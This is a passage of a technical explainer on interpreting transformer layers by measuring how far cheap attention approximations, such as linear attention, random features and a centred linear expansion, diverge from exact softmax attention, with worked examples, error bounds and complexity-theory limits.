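# Comparing exact attention with a cheap approximation as a way to interpret transformer models

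## Exact attention, cheap approximations and the gap between them

The central operation of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, is attention, which combines information from different places in a text. The computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have devised many formulas that take the same inputs and produce roughly the same result with less computation. The accuracy of these approximations varies from one part of a model to another and from one text to the next. If a formula reproduces one layer almost perfectly but fails badly on another, the two layers may do different kinds of work, and measuring the approximation error in each would be a way to find out.

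There is no standard method for interpreting transformers by comparing exact attention with an approximation, and no agreed name for the approach. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were trying to make models faster or studying something else, and who computed the difference between the two, or something close to it, as part of that work.

### From text to attention weights

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as whole words for simplicity, which is harmless here too. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes every position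 separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. Its base model used vectors of 512 numbers and ran eight heads in each attention step. Heads are copies of the attention calculation that run side by side, each with its own trained parameters.

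For every token, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three trained matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. The vocabulary comes from databases, where a query matches a key and brings back the value stored under it. Attention is a soft version of this. Instead of returning one value, the head returns a weighted average of many, with more weight on those whose keys resemble the query. For the token at position t:

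sₜᵢ = qₜ·kᵢ / √d

aₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜⱼ)

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The positions i and j run from the start of the text up to t, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The score is sₜᵢ, the attention weight is aₜᵢ, and the head's output is yₜ. The softmax function in the middle line turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the whole operation is called softmax attention.

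Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the components of q and k were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, for large d, unscaled scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, which makes training hard.

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and a lead of only 2 in score gives the first token about seven times the weight of each of the others.

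Exact attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. A text of n tokens has about n² pairs of query and key, and each pair needs a dot product of length d. One head therefore needs on the order of n²d operations, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation.

### Taking the query out of the sum

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from the observation that the exponential is only one possible measure of similarity between a query and a key. Any non-negative function sim(q, k) will do:

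yₜ = Σᵢ sim(qₜ, kᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ sim(qₜ, kᵢ)

Now choose a similarity that splits into two factors, sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), where the feature map φ turns a vector of length d into a vector of m features. The factor φ(qₜ) is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside:

yₜ = φ(qₜ)ᵀ [Σᵢ φ(kᵢ) vᵢᵀ] / φ(qₜ)ᵀ [Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)]

Because matrix multiplication is associative, combining the keys with the values first and then bringing in the query gives the same result as the original order. The two bracketed sums no longer contain the query, so the model can compute them once, as an m by d table and a list of m numbers, and reuse them for every query. When tokens can't attend to later ones, the sums become running totals, and each new token adds one term to each. This method, called linear attention, takes about n·d·m operations instead of n²d. With 10,000 tokens and d and m both at 128, it takes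 about 160 million operations per head instead of 12.8 billion. With 100 tokens, it saves no operations.

The running totals also stay the same size however long the text gets, so linear attention has to compress all past keys and values into one table. Softmax attention keeps each of them in memory.

A feature map φ that matches the exponential exactly needs infinitely many features, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out. Any finite φ gives either an approximation to softmax attention or a different operation. Their own choice, φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, applies x + 1 to positive components and eˣ to negative ones. They trained new models with it from scratch, so it only had to keep similarities positive and be easy to train, not imitate the exponential. Some low-compute formulas that could replace softmax attention in a comparison were therefore not designed to approximate it.

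### Kinds of surrogate

A surrogate is a formula that approximates exact attention but takes less compute. The crudest surrogate ignores queries and keys, gives each of n tokens the weight 1/n, and returns the plain average of the values. Serret and colleagues obtain it as the limiting case of a polynomial similarity, (q·k)ᵖ, with p set to zero.

First-order approximations replace the exponential in softmax attention with the first two terms of its series, exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, where s is the attention score. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) shows that each term of the series is itself a form of linear attention. The s term needs no feature map, but the s² term needs a table with d² rows and the s³ term one with d³, which is 262,144 rows for d = 64. Stopping at 1 + s gives the form of linear attention that *Statistical Advantage of Softmax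 Attention* (2025) analyses. It takes little compute and is accurate for scores near zero, but at a score of 2 it gives 3 where the exponential gives 7.39, and below −1 it is negative.

Random features take a statistical route to the same target. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, used the identity

exp(x·y) = E[ exp(ω·x − ‖x‖²/2) · exp(ω·y − ‖y‖²/2) ]

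where x and y are the rescaled query and key, and the average runs over random vectors ω from a normal distribution. Draw m such vectors, and the m exponentials of x form a feature map whose dot products equal exp(x·y) on average. An older recipe with sines and cosines is also right on average, but its features can be negative. For pairs of low relevance, which are most pairs, its estimates swing widely around a true value close to zero. Choromanski and colleagues found that the sum in the denominator could then come out negative, and that models either failed to train or trained poorly.

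The feature map can also be learned. In *Low-Rank Linearizing of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) froze existing models and trained small maps for each head's queries and keys so that the linear output came close to the softmax output. For Llama 3 8B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the maps added about 16.8 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model. Llama rotates its queries and keys to encode position before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues applied their maps after that rotation, so the softmax and linear formulas start from the same vectors.

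The last family treats the running total as a memory to manage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, cover most of it with one formula:

Sₜ = Mₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ,  yₜ = qₜᵀ Sₜ

If the matrix Mₜ is the identity, old entries never fade and the formula is plain linear attention without a denominator. If Mₜ is a diagonal matrix of numbers between 0 and 1, it acts as a gate that makes old content fade at a rate that depends on the current token. The delta rule removes old content more selectively. It sets Mₜ = I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ, which subtracts some of what the memory returns for the key kₜ before adding the new value under that key. If the key has length one and βₜ = 1, the updated memory returns exactly vₜ for that key, whereas plain linear attention would return vₜ plus whatever it returned for that key before.

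Gated DeltaNet combines the two ideas and has several recent descendants. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate gates for erasing and writing, and *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows how it reduces to the earlier versions when those gates are equal. However, *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) points out that erasing still happens around the incoming token's key, so stale content under another key can fade but cannot be selectively removed.

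Gates complicate the use of a surrogate to interpret an existing model, because that model has no gates. Li and colleagues had to initialize the gate parameters randomly and train them, so a gated surrogate contains learned components that the original lacks.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution P over tokens. Attention is sharp when the entropy of this distribution, H(P) = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ, is low. Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log n, when n tokens share the weight equally.

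The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q agree and grows as Q puts too little weight where P puts a lot. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses the special case where Q is uniform and the formula reduces to log n − H(P). Comparing a head with the constant surrogate therefore measures how sharp the head is.

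The weight gap is the difference between the exact and surrogate weights, measured for example by KL(P‖Q), where P is the exact weights and Q is the surrogate weights. The output gap is the difference between the two output vectors, y and ŷ, usually measured as a distance or a mean squared error. The table shows both gaps for the three tokens with scores 2, 0 and 0, assuming value vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1).

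| Formula | Weights | Weight gap (nats) | Output | Output gap (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | – | (0.79, 0.21) | – |
| First-order, 1 + s | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.08 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.26 |
| Constant | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.43 | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.64 |

The output gap can be zero even when the weight gap is not. If all three value vectors were identical, every formula in the table would return the same output, whatever the weights. The KL weight gap is undefined for some surrogates, such as the gated and delta-rule formulas, because they can give a token negative influence and do not make the weights sum to one. Their output gap is still well defined.

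The third measurement, the replacement effect, is the change in the model's final predictions when the surrogate replaces the exact attention. Li and colleagues measure something close to it. They convert every layer of a model to linear attention, restore a single layer to softmax, retrain briefly, and compute the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the converted model's. A layer counts as important if restoring it brings the predictions much closer to the original. The other layers can compensate during retraining, so a replacement effect measured afterward is not the same quantity as one measured without retraining.

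### Own activations or free running

There are two ways to run the comparison. In the first, the surrogate receives the queries, keys and values that the real model computes at each layer. The difference between the two is recorded, but only the exact output goes on to the next layer. Zhang and colleagues train their feature maps this way and call it "teacher-forcing". The gap at layer 20 then comes from layer 20 alone, because the surrogate's errors at earlier layers never reach it. "Weight gap" and "output gap" here always refer to gaps measured this way.

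The alternative is to put surrogates in every layer and let the converted model run on its own. The error at the first layer then changes the input to the second, which computes different queries, keys and values, and the same happens at each later layer. By layer 20 the two models are processing different vectors, so a difference between their outputs there combines the error of that layer's surrogate with the effects of errors in earlier layers.

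Perplexities reported by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distinction matters. Perplexity measures prediction error; a value of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They trained feature maps of two designs on real activations, for Llama 3 8B and for Mistral 7B, and then swapped them in everywhere at once. Without further adjustment, the four converted models had perplexities between 19 and 79. Light finetuning lowered all four to between 3 and 4.2. Some of the initial damage must come from local errors that training had failed to remove, and we can't tell from these figures how much came from those and how much from errors accumulating across layers. But fitting the maps layer by layer to correct inputs was clearly not enough to produce a working model.

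### Why the output gap is the cheap one to measure

Attention weights are usually unavailable for comparison, even though they show directly which tokens a head draws on. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) noticed in *FlashAttention* that standard implementations spend much of their time moving the n-by-n table of weights in and out of the GPU's main memory. Their program computes softmax attention in small blocks on the chip, keeps a running maximum and sum for each query so that the blocks combine correctly, and never writes out the full table. The result is exact and the arithmetic still grows as n²d, but the extra memory grows only with n. On the language model GPT-2 medium, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard version but finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Later versions, and the variant for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell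 via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), mostly change how the hardware schedules those blocks.

A text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion permitted pairs of query and key. At two bytes per weight, that is 10 gigabytes for one head, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads. The output vectors of the same head take up about 26 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues chose to match outputs for this reason. The fast program computes y, the linear formula computes ŷ, and memory grows with n instead of n². Existing fast software does not provide the full weight gap for every head over a long text without extra work. Researchers who want to compare weights can use short texts, recompute the weights for a sample of queries, or write a special program that adds up the divergence block by block.

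### What a gap might mean

What can we learn about a model from measuring a large gap at one layer and a small one at another?

The gap between exact attention and an approximation has several possible interpretations. It may show which algorithm a layer runs, an idea close to *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), which examines whether trained softmax layers behave like linear ones. It may also show where a model needs to look up particular earlier tokens exactly, which a table of fixed size cannot do. A more practical view, which draws on van Dijk's work with the constant surrogate, is that divergence from a simple baseline shows when an answer is unreliable. Finally, the gap may mostly measure the approximation itself, in which case a different feature map would give a different picture of the same model.

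## What determines the size of the gap

All four interpretations are based on the assumption that we can learn something about a layer from its gap. How much we can learn depends on what makes the gap large or small, which we can work out by hand for the simplest surrogates.

### Expanding attention around a plain average

Take one head and one query that can draw on n tokens, with scores s₁, …, sₙ and values v₁, …, vₙ. Let s̄ and v̄ be their plain averages, and let E stand for a plain average over the n tokens. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, since it divides every exponential by the same factor. So we can subtract s̄ and write the head's output as

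y = E[exp(s − s̄) v] / E[exp(s − s̄)]

Now replace each exponential with its series, 1 + (s − s̄) + (s − s̄)²/2 + …. In the denominator the first-order term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Dividing out and collecting terms of the same order gives

y = v̄ + E[(s − s̄)(v − v̄)] + ½ E[(s − s̄)²(v − v̄)] + …

The first term is the output of the constant surrogate. The second is the covariance of scores and values, which moves the output toward the values of tokens that score above average. The third is half of a third joint central moment, and it matters when tokens with scores far above or below average have values that differ from the rest. Later terms involve higher powers of the scores and are more complicated. The next one is (1/6)(E[(s − s̄)³(v − v̄)] − 3 E[(s − s̄)²] E[(s − s̄)(v − v̄)]).

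Keeping only the first two terms gives a surrogate with the weights

âⱼ = (1 + sⱼ − s̄) / n

which we can call the centred linear surrogate. It is a form of linear attention. Because each score is a dot product, the covariance term equals qᵀC/√d, where C = E[(k − k̄)(v − v̄)ᵀ] is a d by d table that does not involve the query, and a program can maintain C from running totals. Image models already use a close relative called InLine attention, which Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, describe as linear attention with the plain dot product and a normalization based on subtraction.

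Centring matters because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but changes the weights under the first-order formula 1 + s, which expands the exponential around a score of zero. For the scores 2, 0 and 0, 1 + s gives the first token a weight of 0.60, against 0.79 under softmax. Adding 10 to every score lowers the 1 + s weight to 13/35, or 0.37, while the softmax weight stays at 0.79. The centred surrogate gives 0.78 in both cases. A head whose keys share a large common component could therefore show a big gap under 1 + s because of that component, even though it has no effect on the model.

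A network trained from scratch can adapt to a different denominator. Mongaras and Larson trained models of about 300 million parameters with a simple vector norm in place of the softmax denominator, and the loss followed that of ordinary softmax attention precisely. Models that used a learned gate instead did slightly worse and were less stable. But an existing model learned its queries and keys with the softmax denominator, so a surrogate that gets the denominator wrong will show a gap.

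With the centred surrogate, the output gap consists of the third and later terms, which depend on the values as well as the scores. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. If their values are 1, 0 and −1, the third term is zero by symmetry, and the exact and linear outputs are 0.1325 and 0.1333. Changing the values to 1, 0 and 1 leaves both the exact and surrogate attention weights the same, but the outputs become 0.6711 and 0.6667, and the gap is about five times as large.

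There is also a guarantee. Imagine multiplying all the scores by a number β that rises from 0 to 1, so that attention goes from uniform to its actual form. The second derivative of the output with respect to β is the third joint moment again, computed with the attention weights at that β. If no value vector is longer than B, this moment is at most 2B times the variance of the scores, and the variance of numbers that all lie within a range R is at most R²/4. By Taylor's theorem the error of the first two terms is at most half the largest second derivative, so

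output gap ≤ B R² / 4

where R is the highest score minus the lowest. A score range of 0.4 limits the gap to 4% of B. The guarantee says that a narrow range of scores produces a small gap, and it would be convenient for interpretation if the converse held as well.

### A small gap with sharp attention

An example with four tokens shows how the gap depends on the scores. Let the values be 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the scores s, 0, 0 and 0, so that the output is the weight on the first token. The exact output is eˢ/(eˢ + 3). The average score is s/4, so the centred linear surrogate gives 1/4 + 3s/16, which is a straight line in s.

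| Score s | Exact output | Linear output | Exact minus linear | Surrogate weight on each other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.332 | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.625 | 0.086 | 0.125 |
| 3.6 | 0.924 | 0.925 | −0.001 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 1.000 | −0.052 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 1.750 | −0.751 | −0.25 |

At s = 0.4 the surrogate is accurate because the scores are close together and the higher-order terms are small. The gap grows to a maximum of 0.088 near s = 2.2. After that, the exact output flattens out below 1 while the surrogate's output keeps rising linearly, so the two cross just before s = 3.6. The gap there is practically zero even though attention is sharp, with the first token getting about 37 times the weight of each of the others.

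The weight gap doesn't help here, because the three other tokens share the remaining weight equally under both formulas. If the formulas give the first token the same weight, they give every token the same weight, and the KL divergence and the output gap are both zero. Entropy, a rival measure, does distinguish the cases, since it is about a quarter of its maximum at s = 3.6 and almost at its maximum at s = 0.4. An output gap of about 0.05 is just as ambiguous. It occurs at s = 1.2, at s = 3.1 and, with the opposite sign, at s = 4.

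Using a better approximation doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Adding the third term of the expansion, which is 3s²/64 in this example, helps at s = 0.4, where the approximation becomes 0.3325 against an exact 0.3321. At s = 2 it overshoots, giving 0.81 against 0.71, and is slightly worse than the straight line. At s = 3.6 it gives 1.53. More terms would eventually make the approximation accurate at s = 2 but not at s = 3.6. The series for the exponential converges for every score, but attention divides one such series by another, and the quotient converges only for scores closer to the origin than the denominator's nearest zero in the complex plane. Here that zero occurs where eˢ = −3, at a distance of √((ln 3)² + π²), or about 3.33, from the origin. The linear surrogate's match with the exact output at s = 3.6 is therefore an accident, because the full expansion doesn't converge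 there.

I expect exact coincidences of this kind to be rare in real models, and partial ones, in which errors of opposite sign shrink the gap, to be fairly common. The table depends on the fraction of tokens that have the high score, so it also applies to 1,000 tokens of which 250 score s and the rest score 0. But with a single high-scoring token among n, the surrogate's weight reaches 1 only at s = n, so scores are too low to reach the crossing except in short texts. When the scores take many different values, the two curves also won't cross for every token at once.

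The last column of the table shows another problem. The surrogate's weights always sum to one, but a token's weight is negative when its score is more than 1 below the average. At s = 4 the three other tokens get zero weight, and the KL divergence from the exact weights is infinite. Above s = 4 their weights are negative, and the divergence is undefined. This can happen without extreme scores. Under the assumption that Vaswani and colleagues used to justify dividing by √d, scores have a variance of 1, and if they are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of tokens score more than 1 below the average. For this surrogate, the output gap can therefore be computed in many cases where the KL divergence can't.

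### Noise from random features

When a surrogate is built from random features, like the one Choromanski and colleagues designed, part of the gap is sampling noise, because the output changes with each draw of the random vectors. The centred linear surrogate doesn't add this noise, since it always returns the same output for the same inputs.

Let q and k now be the rescaled query and key, each divided by the fourth root of d so that q·k is the score. For one random vector ω with independent standard normal entries, the estimate of exp(q·k) is

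Z = exp(ω·(q + k) − (‖q‖² + ‖k‖²)/2)

The dot product ω·(q + k) is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖q + k‖², so its exponential has mean exp(‖q + k‖²/2). The mean of Z is therefore exp((‖q + k‖² − ‖q‖² − ‖k‖²)/2). The squared lengths cancel and leave exp(q·k), so the estimate is unbiased.

The same rule gives the variance. Squaring Z doubles the exponent, and the average of Z² comes out as exp(‖q + k‖²) times the square of the average of Z. Averaging over m independent random vectors divides the variance by m, so

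relative variance = (exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1) / m

With m = 128 random vectors, the typical error is about 12% of the true value when ‖q + k‖² = 1 (relative variance 0.013) and 13 times the true value when ‖q + k‖² = 10 (relative variance 172). Reducing the error to 10% takes 172 random vectors in the first case and 2.2 million in the second.

A value of 10 for ‖q + k‖² is not unusual. If a query and a key have the same length and direction, ‖q + k‖² is four times their score, so a score of 2.5 is enough to reach it. If the components are independent with variance 1, a head with d = 128 has an average ‖q + k‖² of about 23. Because ‖q + k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² + 2q·k, among keys of equal length the estimate is noisiest for those with the highest scores, which matter most to the output. The attention weights are somewhat more accurate than the individual estimates because all keys share the same random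 vectors, so some of the error cancels when the formula divides by the sum. For identical keys, it cancels completely.

This noise can also look like a systematic error. At ‖q + k‖² = 10, about 94% of single draws fall below the true value, and the median draw is less than 1% of it. The average is correct only because of rare, very large draws. Someone who ran the comparison once with a modest m would probably find that the surrogate underestimated the highest-scoring tokens, and might mistake this for a property of the head.

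Repeating the comparison with fresh random vectors separates systematic error from noise. The average squared output gap is the sum of a systematic part, ‖E[ŷ] − y‖², and the variance of ŷ, where E now averages over draws. For two independent draws ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, the dot product (ŷ₁ − y)·(ŷ₂ − y) equals the systematic part on average, because the noise in the two draws is unrelated. Random features have some systematic error at any finite m, because the numerator and denominator are each right on average but their quotient is not. This error shrinks toward zero as m grows. The error of the centred linear surrogate is the same in every repetition.

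### From the weight gap to the output gap

When the surrogate's weights do form a probability distribution, a small weight gap guarantees a small output gap. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the proof as part of a Bayesian account of attention, but the argument needs nothing Bayesian. The difference between the outputs is Σⱼ (âⱼ − aⱼ)vⱼ. If no value vector is longer than B, the triangle inequality gives

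‖ŷ − y‖ ≤ B Σⱼ |âⱼ − aⱼ|

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the sum on the right is at most √(2 KL(P‖Q)), where P is the exact distribution and Q the surrogate's. Hence

output gap ≤ B √(2 KL(P‖Q))

In the earlier three-token example, the bound allows an output gap of up to 0.40 for the first-order formula and 0.93 for the constant surrogate. The actual gaps were 0.26 and 0.64. The bound is useful only for small divergences. From 2 nats upward it is at least 2B, and two averages of vectors no longer than B cannot be more than 2B apart anyway.

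Defining B as the greatest distance of any value from the values' average, instead of the greatest length, can lower the bound. This is valid because both sets of weights sum to one, so subtracting a fixed vector from every value doesn't change the difference between the two outputs. The bound becomes much lower for a head whose values are all nearly alike. If a surrogate has negative weights, Pinsker's inequality does not apply, but the inequality before it does, so the bound can use the summed absolute difference of the weights instead of the KL divergence.

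A small gap in outputs does not imply a small gap in weights, because very different weights can produce the same output. In experiments on image models, Qin and colleagues copied query, key and value matrices from models trained with softmax attention into models with five kinds of linear attention. With everything else initialized at random, the copied matrices barely helped and were sometimes worse than random ones. Training the linear attention to reproduce the softmax outputs recovered most of the lost accuracy, and Qin and colleagues conclude that distillation from softmax to linear attention should match outputs, not attention weights. A linear layer can apparently learn to produce much the same output with different weights, in which case the weight gap would overstate the difference that reaches the rest of the network.

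### Large entries and the limits of fast attention

The size of the scores determines whether the particular surrogate discussed so far works. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), the complexity theorists Alman and Song addressed the broader question of when any fast algorithm can work. Their answer depends on b, the largest entry in the queries, keys and values. They assumed the head dimension d grows no faster than log n, and divided dot products by d instead of √d, so that no score can exceed b².

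If b grows more slowly than √(log n), their algorithm approximates attention in almost linear time, n^(1+o(1)), with an error below any fixed power of 1/n. It replaces the exponential with a polynomial that is accurate for all scores between −b² and b². Like the truncated series, this is linear attention with a very large feature map. If each approximate exponential has a relative error of at most ε, so does their sum, and each entry of the output is off by at most 2εb. The method is of theoretical interest only, because at d = 128 even a polynomial of degree 4 requires about 12 million features.

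The threshold depends on log n because a token needs a score about log n above all the others to get half of the total weight among n tokens. Its exponential has to match the sum of the n − 1 others. For 100,000 tokens, that is a lead of 11.5. When b² is small compared with log n, such leads are impossible, and no token's weight can exceed exp(2b²)/n. The fast algorithm therefore has a guarantee only for heads that spread their attention widely, and the moment expansion also works best for these heads.

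Alman and Song proved a matching lower bound for larger entries. If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, then once b reaches a certain multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can achieve this accuracy in time n^(2−c) for any fixed c above zero. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with k variables each can be true. The hypothesis is that as k grows, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2^m assignments of m variables.

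SETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in far less than exponential time, together with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with an independent refutation of the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which SETH implies. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof a month later. Alman and Song's fast algorithm is unaffected because it never depended on SETH. Their lower bound did depend on it and is now unsupported, though it could still be true. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, makes the general point that the failure of these hypotheses does not refute the statements researchers had derived from them.

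### Can the lower bound rest on something else?

The natural candidate is the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Given n vectors of zeros and ones, with length proportional to log n, the problem is to find two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. The conjecture says that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−c) steps, with the same fixed c > 0, for every constant of proportionality. SETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture could hold even if SETH is false.

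Alman and Song show, without relying on unproved assumptions, that a fast attention algorithm would also find approximately nearest neighbours. They use the vectors of one set as queries and those of another as keys, so the closest pairs produce the largest attention scores. Padding keeps the denominators balanced so that the large scores remain visible in the output. Their proof depends on SETH only through an earlier theorem by Aviad Rubinstein, which shows that such neighbours are hard to find if SETH is true.

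Chen and Williams (2019), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, proved that finding an orthogonal pair and approximating the closest pair between two sets are equally hard, in the sense that either both have algorithms substantially faster than n² or neither does. They also list Rubinstein's theorem among the earlier proofs that start from orthogonal vectors. The attention lower bound should therefore hold if the orthogonal vectors conjecture does, though this is an inference from separate results. The dimensions also need checking, because Chen and Williams allow closest-pair instances of higher dimension than the binary vectors of length proportional to log n that Alman and Song require. Rubinstein's construction produces vectors of the required kind, which seems to resolve the mismatch.

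The conjecture is still open. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the new SAT algorithms are not known to yield a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and that the best existing one improves on n² only slightly. Chukhin also proves, without any unproven assumption, that circuits of depth three, a very restricted kind of computation, need on the order of n² wires to solve the problem for vectors of length just above log n. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a new assumption about a special family of formulas, but for vectors whose length can grow slightly faster than (log n)². Hardness for longer vectors does not carry over to shorter ones, so this result cannot replace SETH in the attention bound. Confidence in the conjecture should also be lower than it was a year ago,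 because Chukhin lists the related 3SUM conjecture among those refuted in the same month.

*Pin down the exact entry-size threshold for fast attention*, from an online collection of open problems, describes an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues that is useful for small heads. When the head dimension d is fixed, it takes about n^(2−1/d) time on n tokens, whatever the size of the entries. This improves on quadratic time by a factor of n^(1/d), which is 1.09 for d = 128 and 100,000 tokens, so the saving would be under 10% even without the algorithm's additional logarithmic factors.

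### Why running time matters little for a diagnostic

A lower bound is a problem for someone building a faster model, but it hardly matters for someone interpreting an existing one, because measuring the gap requires both the exact output and the surrogate's, which always takes more computation than exact attention alone. The surrogate also does not have to be accurate. If it matched softmax attention on every input, the gap would be zero everywhere and we would learn nothing from it.

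The lower bound also concerns worst-case inputs as n goes to infinity, at an error that shrinks as a power of 1/n. It would show that every fast surrogate fails on some queries and keys, but not whether a trained model ever computes them, or in which heads. The four-token example proves, without any hypothesis, that the centred linear surrogate can fail, but only measurements on real activations can show where it does.

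The refutation of SETH shows how far such theorems can be from practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. Even the faster version in the paper's appendix tries every assignment on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

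## Where linear approximations work and where they fail

Two recent theorems about long texts seem to contradict each other. According to one, softmax attention turns into linear attention as the text gets longer, but according to the other, linear attention ends up no better than a constant guess on a task that softmax solves perfectly. Both assume normally distributed tokens, so the type of distribution can't explain the difference.

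### Two limits for long texts

Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, studied a single softmax layer whose L input tokens are independent draws from one distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, the output for a query token z approaches

V m + V Γ Kᵀ Q z

as L grows, where Q, K and V are the layer's query, key and value matrices. Apart from the constant first term, this is linear in z. The reason is a property of the normal distribution. If we multiply a Gaussian density by exp(u·x) and rescale it, we get another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean that has moved by Γu. Softmax attention does exactly this reweighting, with u = KᵀQz.

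The two terms are also the first two terms of the expansion around a plain average. The later terms are joint cumulants (combinations of moments), and they are all zero for Gaussian variables. The centred linear surrogate is therefore exact in this limit, however widely the scores are spread, which does not follow from the bound based on the score range.

The text may have to be very long, though. Boursier and Boyer bound the expected squared difference from the limit by a multiple of ln(L)/Lᶜ, where the exponent c depends on the layer's matrices and can be small. By a rough calculation, if the scores are normally distributed with variance τ², the exponentials of L tokens' scores average out only about as well as L·exp(−τ²) equally weighted tokens would. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is about 3,700 tokens at a variance of 1 and about one token at a variance of 9. At the higher variance,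 a few tokens determine the output, and the limit approximates it poorly.

Boursier and Boyer also compared softmax and linear attention numerically, on tokens made of five Gaussian inputs and a label. When both had the same randomly initialized parameters, their outputs became closer as the prompt length L grew. They then trained both on a regression task in which the layer must infer the relation between inputs and labels from the examples in its prompt. Linear attention had lower error at every length, though the gap shrank as L grew. Every example is equally informative in this task, so a layer that averages over all of them does well.

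The second theorem comes from *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* and concerns a task whose answer depends on one token. Each of the L tokens is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and there are two hidden directions, k\* and v\*. The relevant token is the one with the largest dot product with k\*, and the answer is its rescaled dot product with v\*. Softmax attention can learn this task with zero error at any length. Linear attention with weights 1 + s can only get its error down to

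1 − (1 + f(L)²) / L

where f(L) is the expected value of the largest of L standard normal numbers. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. The formula gives 0.66 for 10 tokens, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000.

The theorems hold different things fixed. Boursier and Boyer fix the layer's matrices and lengthen the text, so the spread of the scores stays the same and any single token's share of the weight goes to zero. The perfect softmax solution to the second task multiplies the scores by an ever larger factor, until the top token has all the weight. With a fixed factor, softmax would also fail to single out the relevant token as the text grew, as the first theorem implies. Whether a head in a real model behaves linearly therefore depends on how widely its scores are spread relative to the length of the text.

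Linear attention can also work when only one token is relevant, provided that token stands out far enough. In another version of the task, the relevant token is shifted along k\*, and the shift can be arbitrarily large. As the shift grows, the error of linear attention falls as the inverse square of the shift, while the error of softmax falls exponentially. Linear attention has trouble when the relevant token is only slightly ahead of the runner-up.

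### Sharp attention and the order of the weights

Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine*, proposed a now-standard explanation for the weakness of early linear attention. They found that softmax attention had two properties that the linear versions of the time lacked: its weights were sharp, and they were monotonic, so a token with a higher score always got more weight.

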